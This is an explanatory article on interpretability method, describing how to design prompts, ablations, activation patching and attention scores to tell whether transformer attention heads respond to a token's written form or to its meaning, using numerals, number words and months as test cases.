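# Testing whether attention heads in language models respond to token format or token content

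## What an attention head does, and what "format" and "content" mean

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT, Llama, Claude and almost every other large language model. It moves information from earlier parts of a text to later parts. A model has many heads. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, has 144, with twelve in each of its twelve layers. Researchers still study it because it is small enough to analyze in detail.

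Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, found two heads in GPT-2 Small that link numerals to earlier numerals and months to earlier months, but do not link people's names to other names. One of their prompts is "Anne born in 2. Chelsea born in 3." The 2 and the 3 are both digits, both numbers, and neighbours in counting order, and each comes straight after the word "in". A link between them is compatible with any of these properties, and the head may respond to only one, so the link alone does not show that the head is a number detector.

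### From text to attention weights

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them for GPT-2). Tokens often don't match whole words. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian" (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*). Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word after it, so " Ralph" in mid-sentence can be one token while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph" (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Models also differ in how they split numbers. Qwen3 splits them mostly into single digits and Olmo3 mainly into groups of three (*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, 2026).

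Changing how an item is written therefore often changes how many tokens it takes up, which makes notations harder to compare. Models appear to use early attention to join the pieces of a split word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports copying the output of one early attention layer from the run on one two-token text into the run on another. This closed 50.8% of the gap between the two runs' late internal states when the tokens were pieces of one word, but only 6.2% when they were two ordinary words. So if a head responds to " eleven" as one token and not to "eleven" as two, the split may be the reason.

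The model turns each token into a vector called an embedding. This is the initial value of the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Both attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the other main component, add to the stream, but MLPs process each position separately. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single head works in a much smaller space, often with 64 or 128 dimensions.

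To compute its attention, a head multiplies the residual stream xᵢ at position i by a learned matrix, which gives a query, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ. A second matrix gives every position j a key, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ. The dot product of query and key is the attention score, and it is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

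Here d is the number of dimensions of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over all positions m up to and including i, since these models cannot attend to later tokens. Aᵢⱼ is the weight from the query token at i to the key token at j. "Token i attends to token j" means only that this weight is large. The attention pattern is the whole table of weights.

The weights for one query always add up to 1, so raising the weight on one key lowers the total weight on the others. Suppose the text is "2 cat 3", and the query at the 3 gives scaled scores of 3 for "2", 0 for "cat" and 1 for the 3 itself. The weights are then about 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11. If the text had another earlier numeral that also scored 3, the weight on the 2 would drop to about 0.46, although its score would be the same.

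A high score can also arise in more than one way. Kamoda and colleagues split the scores in GPT-2's first layer into separate terms. One compares the query token with the key token. Another depends only on the key token and raises its score whatever the query is. Terms for position raise the scores of nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are. A head could therefore match capitalised tokens with each other, or it could give capitalised tokens high scores whatever the query is. Both would be responses to how the text is written.

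### Where a head attends and what it writes

The weights settle how much each earlier token contributes to the head's output. They do not settle what it contributes. For that the head has two more matrices, W_V and W_O, and its output at position i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The model adds this vector to the residual stream at the query's position, where later layers can use it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

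Elhage and colleagues conclude that a head has two separable parts. The QK circuit (W_Q and W_K) determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit (W_V and W_O) determines what it writes from there. For a given attention weight, what the head writes from a position depends only on the residual stream at that position. In the very small models they studied, this produces characteristic errors. For example, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because it cannot adjust what it writes from "keep" to whether the current word is "in" or "at".

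An attention pattern is therefore evidence about the QK circuit only. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose QK and OV circuits use different information. In a poem, the head attends from the end of "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". The QK circuit matches the "ee" sound at the end of a line. The OV circuit does not depend on sound and copies the line break, as a head for verbatim repetition would. A number head could be divided in a similar way, finding earlier numbers because they are digits and then passing on how large they are. Someone who inspected only its attention pattern would say it responds to format, while someone who inspected only its output would say it responds to content.

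After the first layer, the residual stream at a position also contains whatever earlier heads have added to it. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambia-related information at the position of that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The head was responding to a mismatch between countries, which no one could have inferred from the two tokens alone.

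### The possible answers

Token format is how an item is written, including whether it appears as digits, a number word or a Roman numeral, and its script, language, capitalization, leading space and number of tokens. Content is what the item stands for regardless of how it is written, which may be its category, value or meaning. Prompt format is the layout of a whole task, such as an open-ended or multiple-choice question. Usage in the literature varies. *PeekKV* (2026), for instance, uses "format tokens" for punctuation, articles and programming keywords and "content tokens" for the rest, which has little to do with the distinction used here.

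Suppose, then, that a head attends strongly from a later token to an earlier one. The two might share any of the following:

- The same token: "cat" attends to an earlier "cat". In head 0.1 of GPT-2 (layer 0, head 1, both counted from zero), Kamoda and colleagues found that the term comparing two tokens is highest when they are identical.
- The same notation: 7 attends to 3 but not to "three", because 7 and 3 are both digits.
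- The same category: "April" attends to "October", because both are months.
- The same or a neighbouring value: 4 attends to 3 and not to 9.
- The same meaning in another form: "three" attends to 3, or a French word to its English equivalent. Luger and colleagues report heads that match words across languages.
- The same place in an order: "March" attends to "C", because each is third in its own sequence.
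- The same abstract role, meaning the place a token fills in a pattern: after "cat dog cat", the "blue" of "red blue red" attends to "dog".
- The same slot in the prompt's template: the 3 in "Chelsea born in 3" attends to the 2 in "Anne born in 2" because both follow "in", and it would attend to "Paris" there just as well.

A token's notation is part of its format, while its category, value and meaning are part of its content. Its abstract role is neither, since any token can fill that role. A repeated token alone can't show whether a head responds to format or content, because two occurrences of "cat" have the same format and the same content.

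An attention head can attend from one token to another that doesn't resemble it. When head 0.7 of GPT-2 attends from "iens", it favours "sap", because together they make "sapiens". Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied heads in Llama-70B that attend to the one fruit in a list when the prompt asks for a fruit. The query comes from the colon after "Answer", which doesn't resemble a fruit, but the query encodes the condition that the item has to meet.

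Written form can also attract attention without any match. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that, in a task that involves counting characters, most of the important first-layer heads it examines attend more to longer tokens. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the letter case of the part of a prompt that bears on the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, alternating capitals raised that part's share of attention by up to 2.77 percentage points, and full capitals by about 2. All seven non-reasoning text models in the study responded to case. These results are averages over all heads, so they do not show which heads respond. Unusual capitalization can also change the number of tokens, but the researchers note that the effect held across three families of tokenizer.

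### Why "format or content" is several questions

In ordinary text, most of the candidates coincide, and a prompt such as "1 2 3 4" varies none of them independently. Lan and colleagues mixed numerals with months in one prompt and found that tokens of each kind attended to others of the same kind. But numerals differ from months in both notation and category, so the result doesn't separate those two. They tested number words in separate prompts. Separating the candidates requires prompts built for the purpose, such as ones that put "3" and "three" side by side.

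An attention score is a sum, and several matches can contribute to it at once, so better prompts will not always produce a single answer. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off at "Aunt Mary". In the heads that help supply "Sue", they found one match between "Mary" and "the token after Mary", and a second, independent match in which both sides represent the name of an aunt or uncle. These heads respond both to a particular word and to what the name refers to, so it would be a mistake to ask which one they "really" respond to.

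A head can also do unrelated things in different texts. Luger and colleagues describe one that helps to measure line width, links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 (which the tokenizer splits into 1 and 776), and links the pieces of long words. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes this kind of finding as a reason to stop giving each head one name, and proposes describing heads by the residual stream directions they are sensitive to. That seems right as a warning, though a name is still useful if it comes with the range of inputs on which someone has checked it.

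Calling an attention head a "number detector" implies that it responds to "seven" and VII as well as to 7. If the head detects only digits, an engineer who edits it to change how the model handles numbers will change the handling of "7 apples" but perhaps not of "seven apples". Narrower labels can also be too broad. The link between the two tokens of a year appeared to cover 1000 to 1999, but Luger and colleagues tested each year and found that the head attends strongly only up to 1986.

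### Ablation and activation patching

A head can respond to format or content without the model's answer depending on that head. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that the heads whose outputs best track a concept across prompt formats are mostly different from the heads that contribute most to producing the answer. Two interventions test whether the answer depends on a head.

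Ablating a head means replacing its output with something uninformative and measuring how much worse the model does. The replacement may be zero, or the head's average output over unrelated documents, as in Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. Lan and colleagues used averages over corrupted prompts, in which "1 2 3" became "8 1 4", for example.

Activation patching copies an internal value from the run on one prompt into the run on another and measures how the answer changes. Opiełka and colleagues pair a clean prompt (Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?) with a corrupted one whose examples follow no rule (House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?). If copying a head's output from clean prompts into the corrupted run makes "Dirty" more likely, the head carries something that helps produce the answer.

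Patching can also isolate one part of a head. Sharma and colleagues copied only the head's query from a prompt asking for a fruit into a prompt asking for a vehicle. The head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the second prompt's list, so the query must encode the condition "is a fruit".

The difference between the prompts determines what either method can detect. Replacing "1 2 3" with "8 1 4" removes the order but still leaves digits in the prompt. A head that responds only to the presence of digits would give much the same output on both, so ablating it with that average would make it look unimportant.

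## Designing prompts that separate format from content

Like an ablation, an attention pattern can reflect only the differences that the prompts contain. If every number in a prompt is a digit, a head that matches digits and a head that matches numbers of any kind produce the same pattern. To separate them, the experimenter places the items among other words, crosses the type of item with its order, mixes notations within one sequence, and swaps the items' positions.

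### Placing the items among other words

The obvious prompt for studying number sequences, "1 2 3 4", is a poor one for studying attention because every token is a number, so we can't tell what type of token a head selects. *One is 1* (L, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) therefore puts the numbers into short sentences: "Adam is 1. Bob is 2. Claire is 3. Don is 4. Eve is". Lan and colleagues, whose paper grew out of that hackathon report, used frames such as "Table lost in March. Lamp lost in April."

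In this frame, the query "April" can attend to "March", but also to "Table", "Lamp", "lost", "in" or a full stop. The repeated "in" serves as a control. If it attends to the earlier "in" as strongly as "April" attends to "March", the head probably matches similar tokens in general. People's names are a good control for months because English capitalizes both.

The choice of filler affects the model's answers less than one might expect. Lan and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small could only sometimes continue a sequence placed among random words, so they used surrounding text that made sense. They shortened "was lost in" to "lost in" because the predictions hardly changed. L and colleagues used the same names in every prompt and varied only the numbers, so that any difference between two prompts could come only from the numbers.

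### Crossing type with order

A head that links 3 to 2 may respond to their type (both are numerals) or to their order (3 follows 2). Two types of sequence, each either ordered or shuffled, give four cells. With the frame words left out, they look like this:

| | Months in order | Months shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| **Numerals in order** | 2 3 4 5, March April May June | 2 3 4 5, May March June April |
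| **Numerals shuffled** | 4 2 5 3, March April May June | 4 2 5 3, May March June April |

A head that responds only to type links numerals with numerals and months with months in all four cells. A head that depends on order links the numerals only in the top row and the months only in the left-hand column.

Lan and colleagues show attention patterns for two of the cells, the one with both types in order and the one with shuffled numerals and ordered months. Those patterns were enough to separate heads 1.5 and 4.4, which look alike when both types are in order. They do not establish that a head that stops linking shuffled numerals would also stop linking shuffled months. Such a head might still link months in any order, which the right-hand column tests.

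How the experimenter shuffles the numbers also affects which heads the test can distinguish. In "4 2 5 3", no number comes directly after its predecessor, but the 5 still has a 4 two places before it, and the 3 has a 2. A head that finds the next-lower number wherever it appears would still respond, but a head that needs consecutive numbers to be adjacent would not. Drawing new numbers at random, as in "8 1 4", removes both relations, so it can't distinguish these heads. It also changes which numbers appear.

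Other prompt properties can be crossed too. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) crossed eight patterns of repeated symbols, such as AAABAAA, with three sets of symbols (English words, German words and punctuation-like signs) and two prompt formats. They wrote 25 items for each of the 48 combinations. A single symbol set or prompt format can't explain a response that appears across all of these combinations.

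### Mixing notations within one sequence

Crossing numerals with months separates type from order, but not notation from category. Running number words in prompts of their own does not help much either. A head may link "four" to "three" in one prompt and 4 to 3 in another because it matches notation both times. The query 4 needs a choice between a digit and a word:

"Table lost in 2. Lamp lost in three. Chair lost in 4."

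The same slot has to hold a number word in some prompts and a digit in others. L and colleagues used both in prompts that began "One is 1", but the word always came before "is" and the digit always came after it. A head that distinguished the two might have been responding to notation or to position relative to "is".

An attention head can respond to a number regardless of notation only if the model represents numbers in a way that allows it, and there is some evidence that models do. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports training linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a model's internal states, to predict the size of a number in Mistral-7B. One probe covered both ordinary decimals and scientific notation, and on templated prompts it explained over 99.8% of the variance in the logarithm of the number. A later attention head could therefore, in principle,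 read a number's size regardless of its notation. The signal was noisier in natural text, with a median error of about 19% on numbers from arXiv papers, against 2.3% on the templated prompts. The paper attributes the lower error to overfitting to very specific prompts, so a head that looks precise in one template may also be less precise in other text.

Mixing notations also removes a confound that affects numerals on their own. Numbers that are close in value often look alike, as 12 and 13 do because they share a digit. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. Distance in value, on a logarithmic scale, explained about 61% of the variance in the ratings. The number of character edits needed to turn one numeral into the other explained about 21%,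 and the two together explained about 73%. Telling the models to treat the numerals as integers reduced the influence of shared characters but did not remove it.

These are the models' stated ratings, not attention weights, but a head could mix the two kinds of similarity in the same way. To separate them, Marjieh and colleagues built triplets such as 331, 231 and 357. The number 231 differs from 331 by one character and 100 in value, while 357 differs from 331 by two characters and only 26 in value. An experimenter who wants to use only digits could test a supposed neighbouring-value head with such triplets. A mixed prompt avoids this problem because "three" and 4 have no characters in common.

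### Swapping positions

In "2 … three … 4", the item closest to 4 in value is also the closest in the text. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, show that such a coincidence can mislead. They looked for heads in Pythia-14M, a very small language model, that attend from an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb". The second head of the third layer seemed to do this, with an average attention weight of 0.76 on that word. But in all these sentences the word came immediately before the noun. When the researchers inserted a phrase between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of". The first head of the same layer still attended to "friendly".

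Rivière and Trott had also tried a statistical control, which subtracted each head's average attention to the preceding token. At the end of training, the misleading head was the only one in its layer to pass. It gave extra weight to informative words, but only when they were in the right position. Moving the words revealed this dependence on position, which the subtraction had missed.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, give the idea a formal definition. Fix a query, and let s(x, j) be the attention score it gives to a key with content x at position j. Let π be any rearrangement of the earlier positions. The head behaves positionally on that input if, for every π and every j,

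s(x_π(j), j) = s(xⱼ, j)

so that only the place matters and changing its occupant makes no difference. It behaves symbolically if

s(xⱼ, π(j)) = s(xⱼ, j)

so that the score follows the item wherever it goes.

A head can satisfy both conditions only if it gives every earlier key the same score. For example, suppose the earlier keys are 2 and "three". If only the place matters, 2 and "three" get the same score in the nearer place. If only the item matters, "three" gets the same score in both places. So 2 in the nearer place scores the same as "three" in the farther place. Urrutia and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which the variance of the scores is at most the average squared change under the first kind of rearrangement plus the average squared change under the second. A head with very uneven scores must therefore clearly fail at least one condition.

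One test on real models swaps whole blocks of a long prompt and checks whether the average attention stays with the position or moves with the block. The definitions are based on rearranging key vectors, and swapping words is not quite equivalent after the first layer, because earlier heads will have added different context to each word in its new position. A text swap therefore matches the definitions most closely for heads in early layers.

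### A worked example

Combining these steps gives two prompts:

- "Table lost in 2. Lamp lost in three. Chair lost in 4."
- "Table lost in three. Lamp lost in 2. Chair lost in 4."

The measurement is the attention from the query 4 to each of the two earlier numbers. The rival explanations predict the following:

| What the head responds to | Most attention in "2 … three … 4" | Most attention in "three … 2 … 4" |
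|---|---|---|
| Same notation as the query | 2 | 2 |
| Neighbouring value | three | three |
| Recency | three | 2 |
| Any number, in any notation | divided between 2 and three | divided between three and 2 |

Both prompts are needed to tell the four types of head apart. In "2 … three … 4", a neighbouring-value head and a recency head both attend to "three", so this prompt alone can't distinguish them. In "three … 2 … 4", the same problem arises for a notation head and a recency head, which both attend to "2".

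A head that responds only when the whole sequence is in order may attend to the first two numbers in "2 … three … 4" but to other tokens in "three … 2 … 4". The experimenter should therefore record the total weight on those two numbers as well as how it divides between them. Weights of 0.40 and 0.40 suggest a general number head, while 0.01 and 0.01, which is also an even split, suggests a head that isn't responding to the numbers. If the head doesn't respond to the numbers even in "2 … three … 4", running "2 … 3 … 4" will show whether the mixed notation is the cause.

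Real heads will often show a mixture, and the two prompts allow a rough separation of its parts. For a single query, the logarithm of the ratio between two attention weights equals the difference between the two scaled scores, because the softmax denominator cancels. Let p be the head's preference for 2 over "three", and r its preference for the nearer item, and assume that the two simply add. Then

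ln(weight on 2 / weight on "three") = p − r in "2 … three … 4"

ln(weight on 2 / weight on "three") = p + r in "three … 2 … 4"

Half the sum of the two logarithms is p, and half their difference is r. Suppose a head puts 0.30 of its attention on 2 and 0.20 on "three" when "three" is nearer, and 0.60 and 0.10 when 2 is nearer. The digit-to-word ratios are 1.5 and 6, so p ≈ 1.10 and r ≈ 0.69. With position held equal, the head gives the digit about three times the weight of the word, and being nearer about doubles an item's weight.

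A positive p could mean that the head matches the query's notation or that it favours digits in general. The mirrored prompts "3 … two … four" and "two … 3 … four", with the word "four" as the query, distinguish these explanations. A head that matches notation attends to "two" in both prompts, while a head that favours digits attends to "3". A neighbouring-value head also attends to "3" here, but it attended to "three" in the original pair, so the four prompts together distinguish it from a head that favours digits.

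The example is also a fairly weak test of whether a head responds to value, because 2 is close to 4. Replacing the 2 with a 9 increases the difference but breaks the sequence in both prompts. A head that responds only to ordered sequences might not respond to the 9 for that reason alone, so it makes sense to run both versions.

### Tokens, spaces and capitals

All of this assumes that each item is one token, which often isn't true. In GPT-2, some number words split into several tokens without a leading space ("eleven" does, and "seventeen" becomes three tokens), so Lan and colleagues put a space before every number word. Even when a word is a single token both with and without the space, the two tokens are different. Hamilton and Mimno (2025), in *Lost in Space*, point out that the Llama 3.1 vocabulary has separate entries for "culture" with and without a leading space. When they asked Llama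 3.1 8B to rate the similarity of "train" and "underground" from 1 to 5, adding a leading space to the permitted digits changed the rating. In a bare sequence such as "2 3 4", only the first item lacks a leading space. Putting each item in a frame like "lost in 2" gives every item a leading space.

Models differ in how they split numerals into tokens. Llama 2 splits 10, 11 and 12 into separate digits, so Lan and colleagues used only 1 to 9 in its numeral prompts. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among newer models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 keep up to three digits together, while Gemini 2.5 Pro splits numbers digit by digit. Marjieh and colleagues stopped at 999 because every integer up to 999 is a single token in the models they tested.

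When a number spans several tokens, it is not obvious which one should count as the query. Lan and colleagues found that in Llama 2, when a sequence of longer numbers increases in steps that are not multiples of ten, a number's last digit attends to the last digit of an earlier number. When the steps are multiples of ten, the attention is between the digits that change, so the 3 in 300 attends to the 2 in 200. Averaging over all the tokens of each number would obscure this difference.

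Unequal token lengths also shift everything that comes later in the prompt. If "eleven" takes two tokens where "three" takes one, the next item is one position further along, and averaging the two attention patterns combines attention to different words. The usual remedy is to use only single-token words, which requires a new word list for each tokenizer. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) starts from 261 candidate nouns. Between 182 and 258 of them are single tokens, depending on the model, and only about 168 are single tokens in every model it covers. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* reports that the number of single-token English words ranges from about 7,500 for models of the GPT-2 family to about 28,000 for Gemma-2-2B.

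Pinier and colleagues apply a stricter check that seems worth copying. They accept a word only if it is one token both alone and after a space. They then tokenize the prompt with and without its answer, and keep the prompt only if the answer adds exactly one token and leaves the other tokens unchanged. If too few words are single tokens, it may be enough to use words with the same number of tokens. Cho and colleagues worried that rare words gave stronger results only because they had more tokens, so they repeated their experiments using only two-token words and got results that agreed with the original ones.

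Differences in capitalization are easier to overlook. L and colleagues noticed that head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small attended strongly to the final "Five" in a prompt that began "One is 1", but the effect disappeared when the prompt began "one is 1". They first interpreted the effect as a response to number words, but later called that interpretation a red herring. English also capitalizes months but not number words, so comparing the two changes both capitalization and category.

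### Items the model cannot continue

If a model cannot continue a sequence, a head's inactivity on that sequence is weak evidence about whether the head responds to format. Lan and colleagues therefore kept only prompts on which the model gave the correct answer at least twice the probability of the incorrect one. GPT-2 Small can't continue number words above twenty, and it got so many letter sequences wrong that they could use only seven prompts for the alphabet. In a mixed sequence such as "2 … three … 4", both "5" and "five" are reasonable answers, and accepting either seems fairest when the purpose is to check that the model has followed the sequence.

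Checking that the model understands the numerals is especially important with unfamiliar scripts. Reddy and colleagues rewrote arithmetic problems in 20 other numeral scripts and found that accuracy fell by roughly 66 to 87% on average, depending on the model. Llama 3.3 70B identified Myanmar numerals correctly every time but never converted them into ordinary digits correctly. If a head in that model failed to link a Myanmar 3 to an ordinary 3, the head might be bound to notation, or the model might not know what the Myanmar numeral means. Matching the number of tokens would not distinguish between these explanations. Accuracy was lower for scripts that needed more tokens per digit, but a penalty for the scripts themselves remained after the researchers' regression accounted for that.

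However, a model that scores low in one prompt format may still be able to solve the problems. Pinier and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct multiple-choice pattern problems made of punctuation-like symbols. It solved 33.5% of them as plain text and 80.5% in the model's chat format. It is therefore worth trying another prompt format before discarding a set of items.

### Templates that let a head follow the slot

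In "Table lost in 2. Lamp lost in 3.", the 3 comes exactly five tokens after the 2, and both come straight after "in". This regularity makes the attention pattern ambiguous, because a head that attends five tokens back, or to whatever followed the last "in", would look like a number head. Lan and colleagues kept the spacing regular on purpose because it helped GPT-2 Small predict the next item with high probability.

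Models do make use of an item's place in a list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed pairs of texts in which each explanation predicts a different answer. One text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. The researchers copied the model's internal state at the last token from the run on the text about Ann into the run on the text about Tim. There are four possible results:

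- "Jam" means that the state encoded a place in the list, since Ann was second and Joe is second in the other text.
- "Ale" means that it encoded Ann.
- "Pie" means that it pointed to the answer itself.
- "Tea" means that the copying had no effect.

When Gemma 2 2B was given lists of 20 groups, a group's position almost entirely determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of cases in the middle. In a template with three or four items, almost every item is near the beginning or end.

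This risk varies between models. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of test on 22 open models. Many models mark position by rotating the query and key vectors (RoPE). Those that apply RoPE uniformly in every layer relied on place more than those that vary it between layers. Of the answers that one of the three mechanisms could explain, place accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5 72B and 22% in Gemma-4 2B. These figures describe whole models, not single heads, but they suggest that a template that did no harm in one model may mislead in another.

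There are several ways to break the link between item and slot:

- Vary the filler, as in "Table lost in 2. The old lamp lost in three. Chair lost in 4." A head that attends a fixed distance back will now miss the number. The model may also continue the sequence less reliably, so its answers need checking again.
- Put something other than a number in the slot, as in "Table lost in 2. Lamp lost in Paris. Chair lost in 4."
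- Keep the pattern and remove the numbers. L and colleagues repeated "A is A" and found that heads 7.11 and 8.11 still attended from the last token to earlier ones, which suggests a more general role. The early heads that had linked numbers to numbers did not reappear. This was a single prompt, so it is only a hint.
- Subtract the head's usual preference for each position before comparing prompts, as Pinier and colleagues do. This is useful when rewriting the prompts is impractical, although the "lamb" example shows that subtraction can miss a dependence on position.

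### A published template set to build on

The prompts that Lan and colleagues wrote for GPT-2 Small are a good starting point. They use three templates, "<name> born in", "<item> lost in" and "<item> done in", which draw on 136 names and 100 items. Each task (numerals, number words and months) has 1,536 samples divided equally among the templates, which implies 512 per template, although the paper also gives a figure of 1,024, which does not fit the total. Values run from 1 to 12 because there are only twelve months, and every word and number in a sample is a single token.

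The three tasks use the same templates, so matching samples differ only in their sequence items. For example, "Ham bought in February" in one task becomes "Ham bought in 2" in another. The researchers dropped any template that didn't work for every sequence in the set. This prevents a template that happens to suit months from making a head look like a month detector.

The set never mixes notations within a sequence or varies the spacing, so testing for format requires additional prompts. The values from 1 to 12 contain ten runs of three consecutive numbers. Each run can be written as digit-word-digit or word-digit-word, and the first two items can appear in either order. That makes 40 arrangements per template, or 120 across the three templates, not counting changes to names or spacing.

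## Measuring attention on ordered and shuffled sequences

Researchers usually publish an attention pattern as a heatmap, with a row for each query, a column for each key and brighter squares for larger weights. A heatmap shows clearly that numbers attend to numbers, but it is poor for comparing an ordered prompt with a shuffled one, because the reader has to judge by eye how much dimmer a square is. A numerical score for each head on each prompt avoids this problem, provided the experimenter chooses a sensible baseline.

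### Turning the pattern into a score

The obvious score is the average attention weight from each number to every earlier number. It needs a baseline because nearby tokens get more attention, whatever they are. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, averaged the weights over every head and layer of GPT-2. A token ten positions back received about 52% less attention than one five positions back, and a token twenty positions back about 76% less. So a typical head gives a number five tokens back about twice the weight of a filler word ten tokens back, even if it doesn't distinguish numbers from other tokens.

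The baseline should therefore be at the same distance as the number. Only one token stands at any given distance from a query, but the tokens on either side of the earlier number come close, since one is a step nearer and the other a step farther. For a query at position i and an earlier item at position j, this gives

Δᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ − ½(Aᵢ,ⱼ₋₁ + Aᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)

and the head's type score is the average of Δᵢⱼ over all pairs of items. Attention falls steeply at first and then levels off, so the two neighbours together tend to get slightly more than an ordinary token at j would. That makes the score a little conservative.

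The figures below are invented. They show how the score works for "Table lost in 2. Lamp lost in 3. Chair lost in 4."

| Query and key | Distance | Weight on the number | Weight on "in" before it | Weight on the full stop after it | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 4 to 3 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 4 to 2 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

On the ordered sequence, the head's average attention weight on a number is 0.23 and its type score is 0.20. If the same head scores 0.18 on shuffled numbers, it responds mainly to type. If it scores 0.02, it depends on the order or on something else that shuffling removes. The two lists should be the same length, because a longer list leaves less weight for each item.

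This baseline has two weaknesses. First, a head that always attends five tokens back would also get a high score. Calculating the same score for "Table" and "Lamp", and for the repeated "lost" and "in", exposes such a head. Second, "in" and the full stop are very common tokens, and Kamoda and colleagues found that some first-layer heads in GPT-2 give rarer tokens higher attention scores whatever the query is. For head 0.7, the correlation between the query-independent part of the score and the token's frequency was −0.68. A number could therefore get more attention than "in" just because it is rarer. A stricter baseline replaces the number with a less common word than "in", as in "Table lost in Paris. Lamp lost in 3.", and subtracts the weight on "Paris". This breaks the sequence but keeps the distance and the place in the sentence the same.

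### Weight that rests on the first token

Many heads put much of their weight on the first token of a text regardless of what it is, so researchers call that token an attention sink. A common explanation is that a head with nothing to match must still distribute weights that add up to 1. Kamoda and colleagues trace the effect in GPT-2 to how the model rescales each token's vector before attention. The values in the first position's vector vary unusually widely, so the model divides them by an unusually large number. The raw score for that position is negative, and the division brings it closer to zero.

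The attention weight on the first token contributes much less to a head's output than its size suggests. Kamoda and colleagues cite a finding by Gurnee and others that the first token's value vector in GPT-2 Medium is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. A head can therefore attend mainly to the first token while most of the information in its output comes from other tokens.

Value-weighted attention corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the vector that the head would write from that position:

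Vᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ ‖W_O W_V xⱼ‖

Dividing each product by the total for the query turns it into a share. Here is another invented example, for the query 4:

| Key | Attention weight | Length of the written vector | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 9% |
| The number 3 | 0.20 | 10 | 2.00 | 61% |
| All other tokens | 0.20 | 5 | 1.00 | 30% |

This head gives the first token three times as much raw attention weight as the 3, but the 3 supplies most of the head's output as measured by value-weighted attention. The value-weighted shares are still approximate, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them, and a long vector may point in a direction that no later layer uses.

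Value-weighting also brings the OV circuit into a measurement of the QK circuit. Suppose a head attends equally to "2" and "three" but writes a longer vector from digits. Its value-weighted attention will favour the digit, even though its QK circuit does not. To measure the QK circuit, it is better to leave out the first token and rescale the remaining weights. In the earlier example, the 3 then gets 0.20 / 0.40, or half. The weight on the first token is still worth reporting separately, since a large value may mean that no other token matched the head's query.

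The first token can act as an attention sink and distort an average even when it isn't the token being studied. Dangal and Shakya measured attention at distances from 5 to 100 tokens. Llama 3.2 1B seemed to attend 3.7 times as strongly at 100 tokens as at 5 because some of the sampled pairs at 100 ended on the first token, so they excluded that distance. In a bare sequence such as "1 2 3 4", the sink may be one of the numbers. In "Anne born in 2. Chelsea born in 3.", it may be a name, which makes attention from "Chelsea" to "Anne" a poor control. Putting a sentence of filler before the prompt solves both problems.

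### Heads 1.5 and 4.4

*Locating Cross-Task Sequence Continuation Circuits in Transformers* (Lan and Barez, 2023) is the main published case of a shuffling test on attention heads. Lan and colleagues extended this first version in 2024. The two models they studied, GPT-2 Small and Llama-2-7B, are now old.

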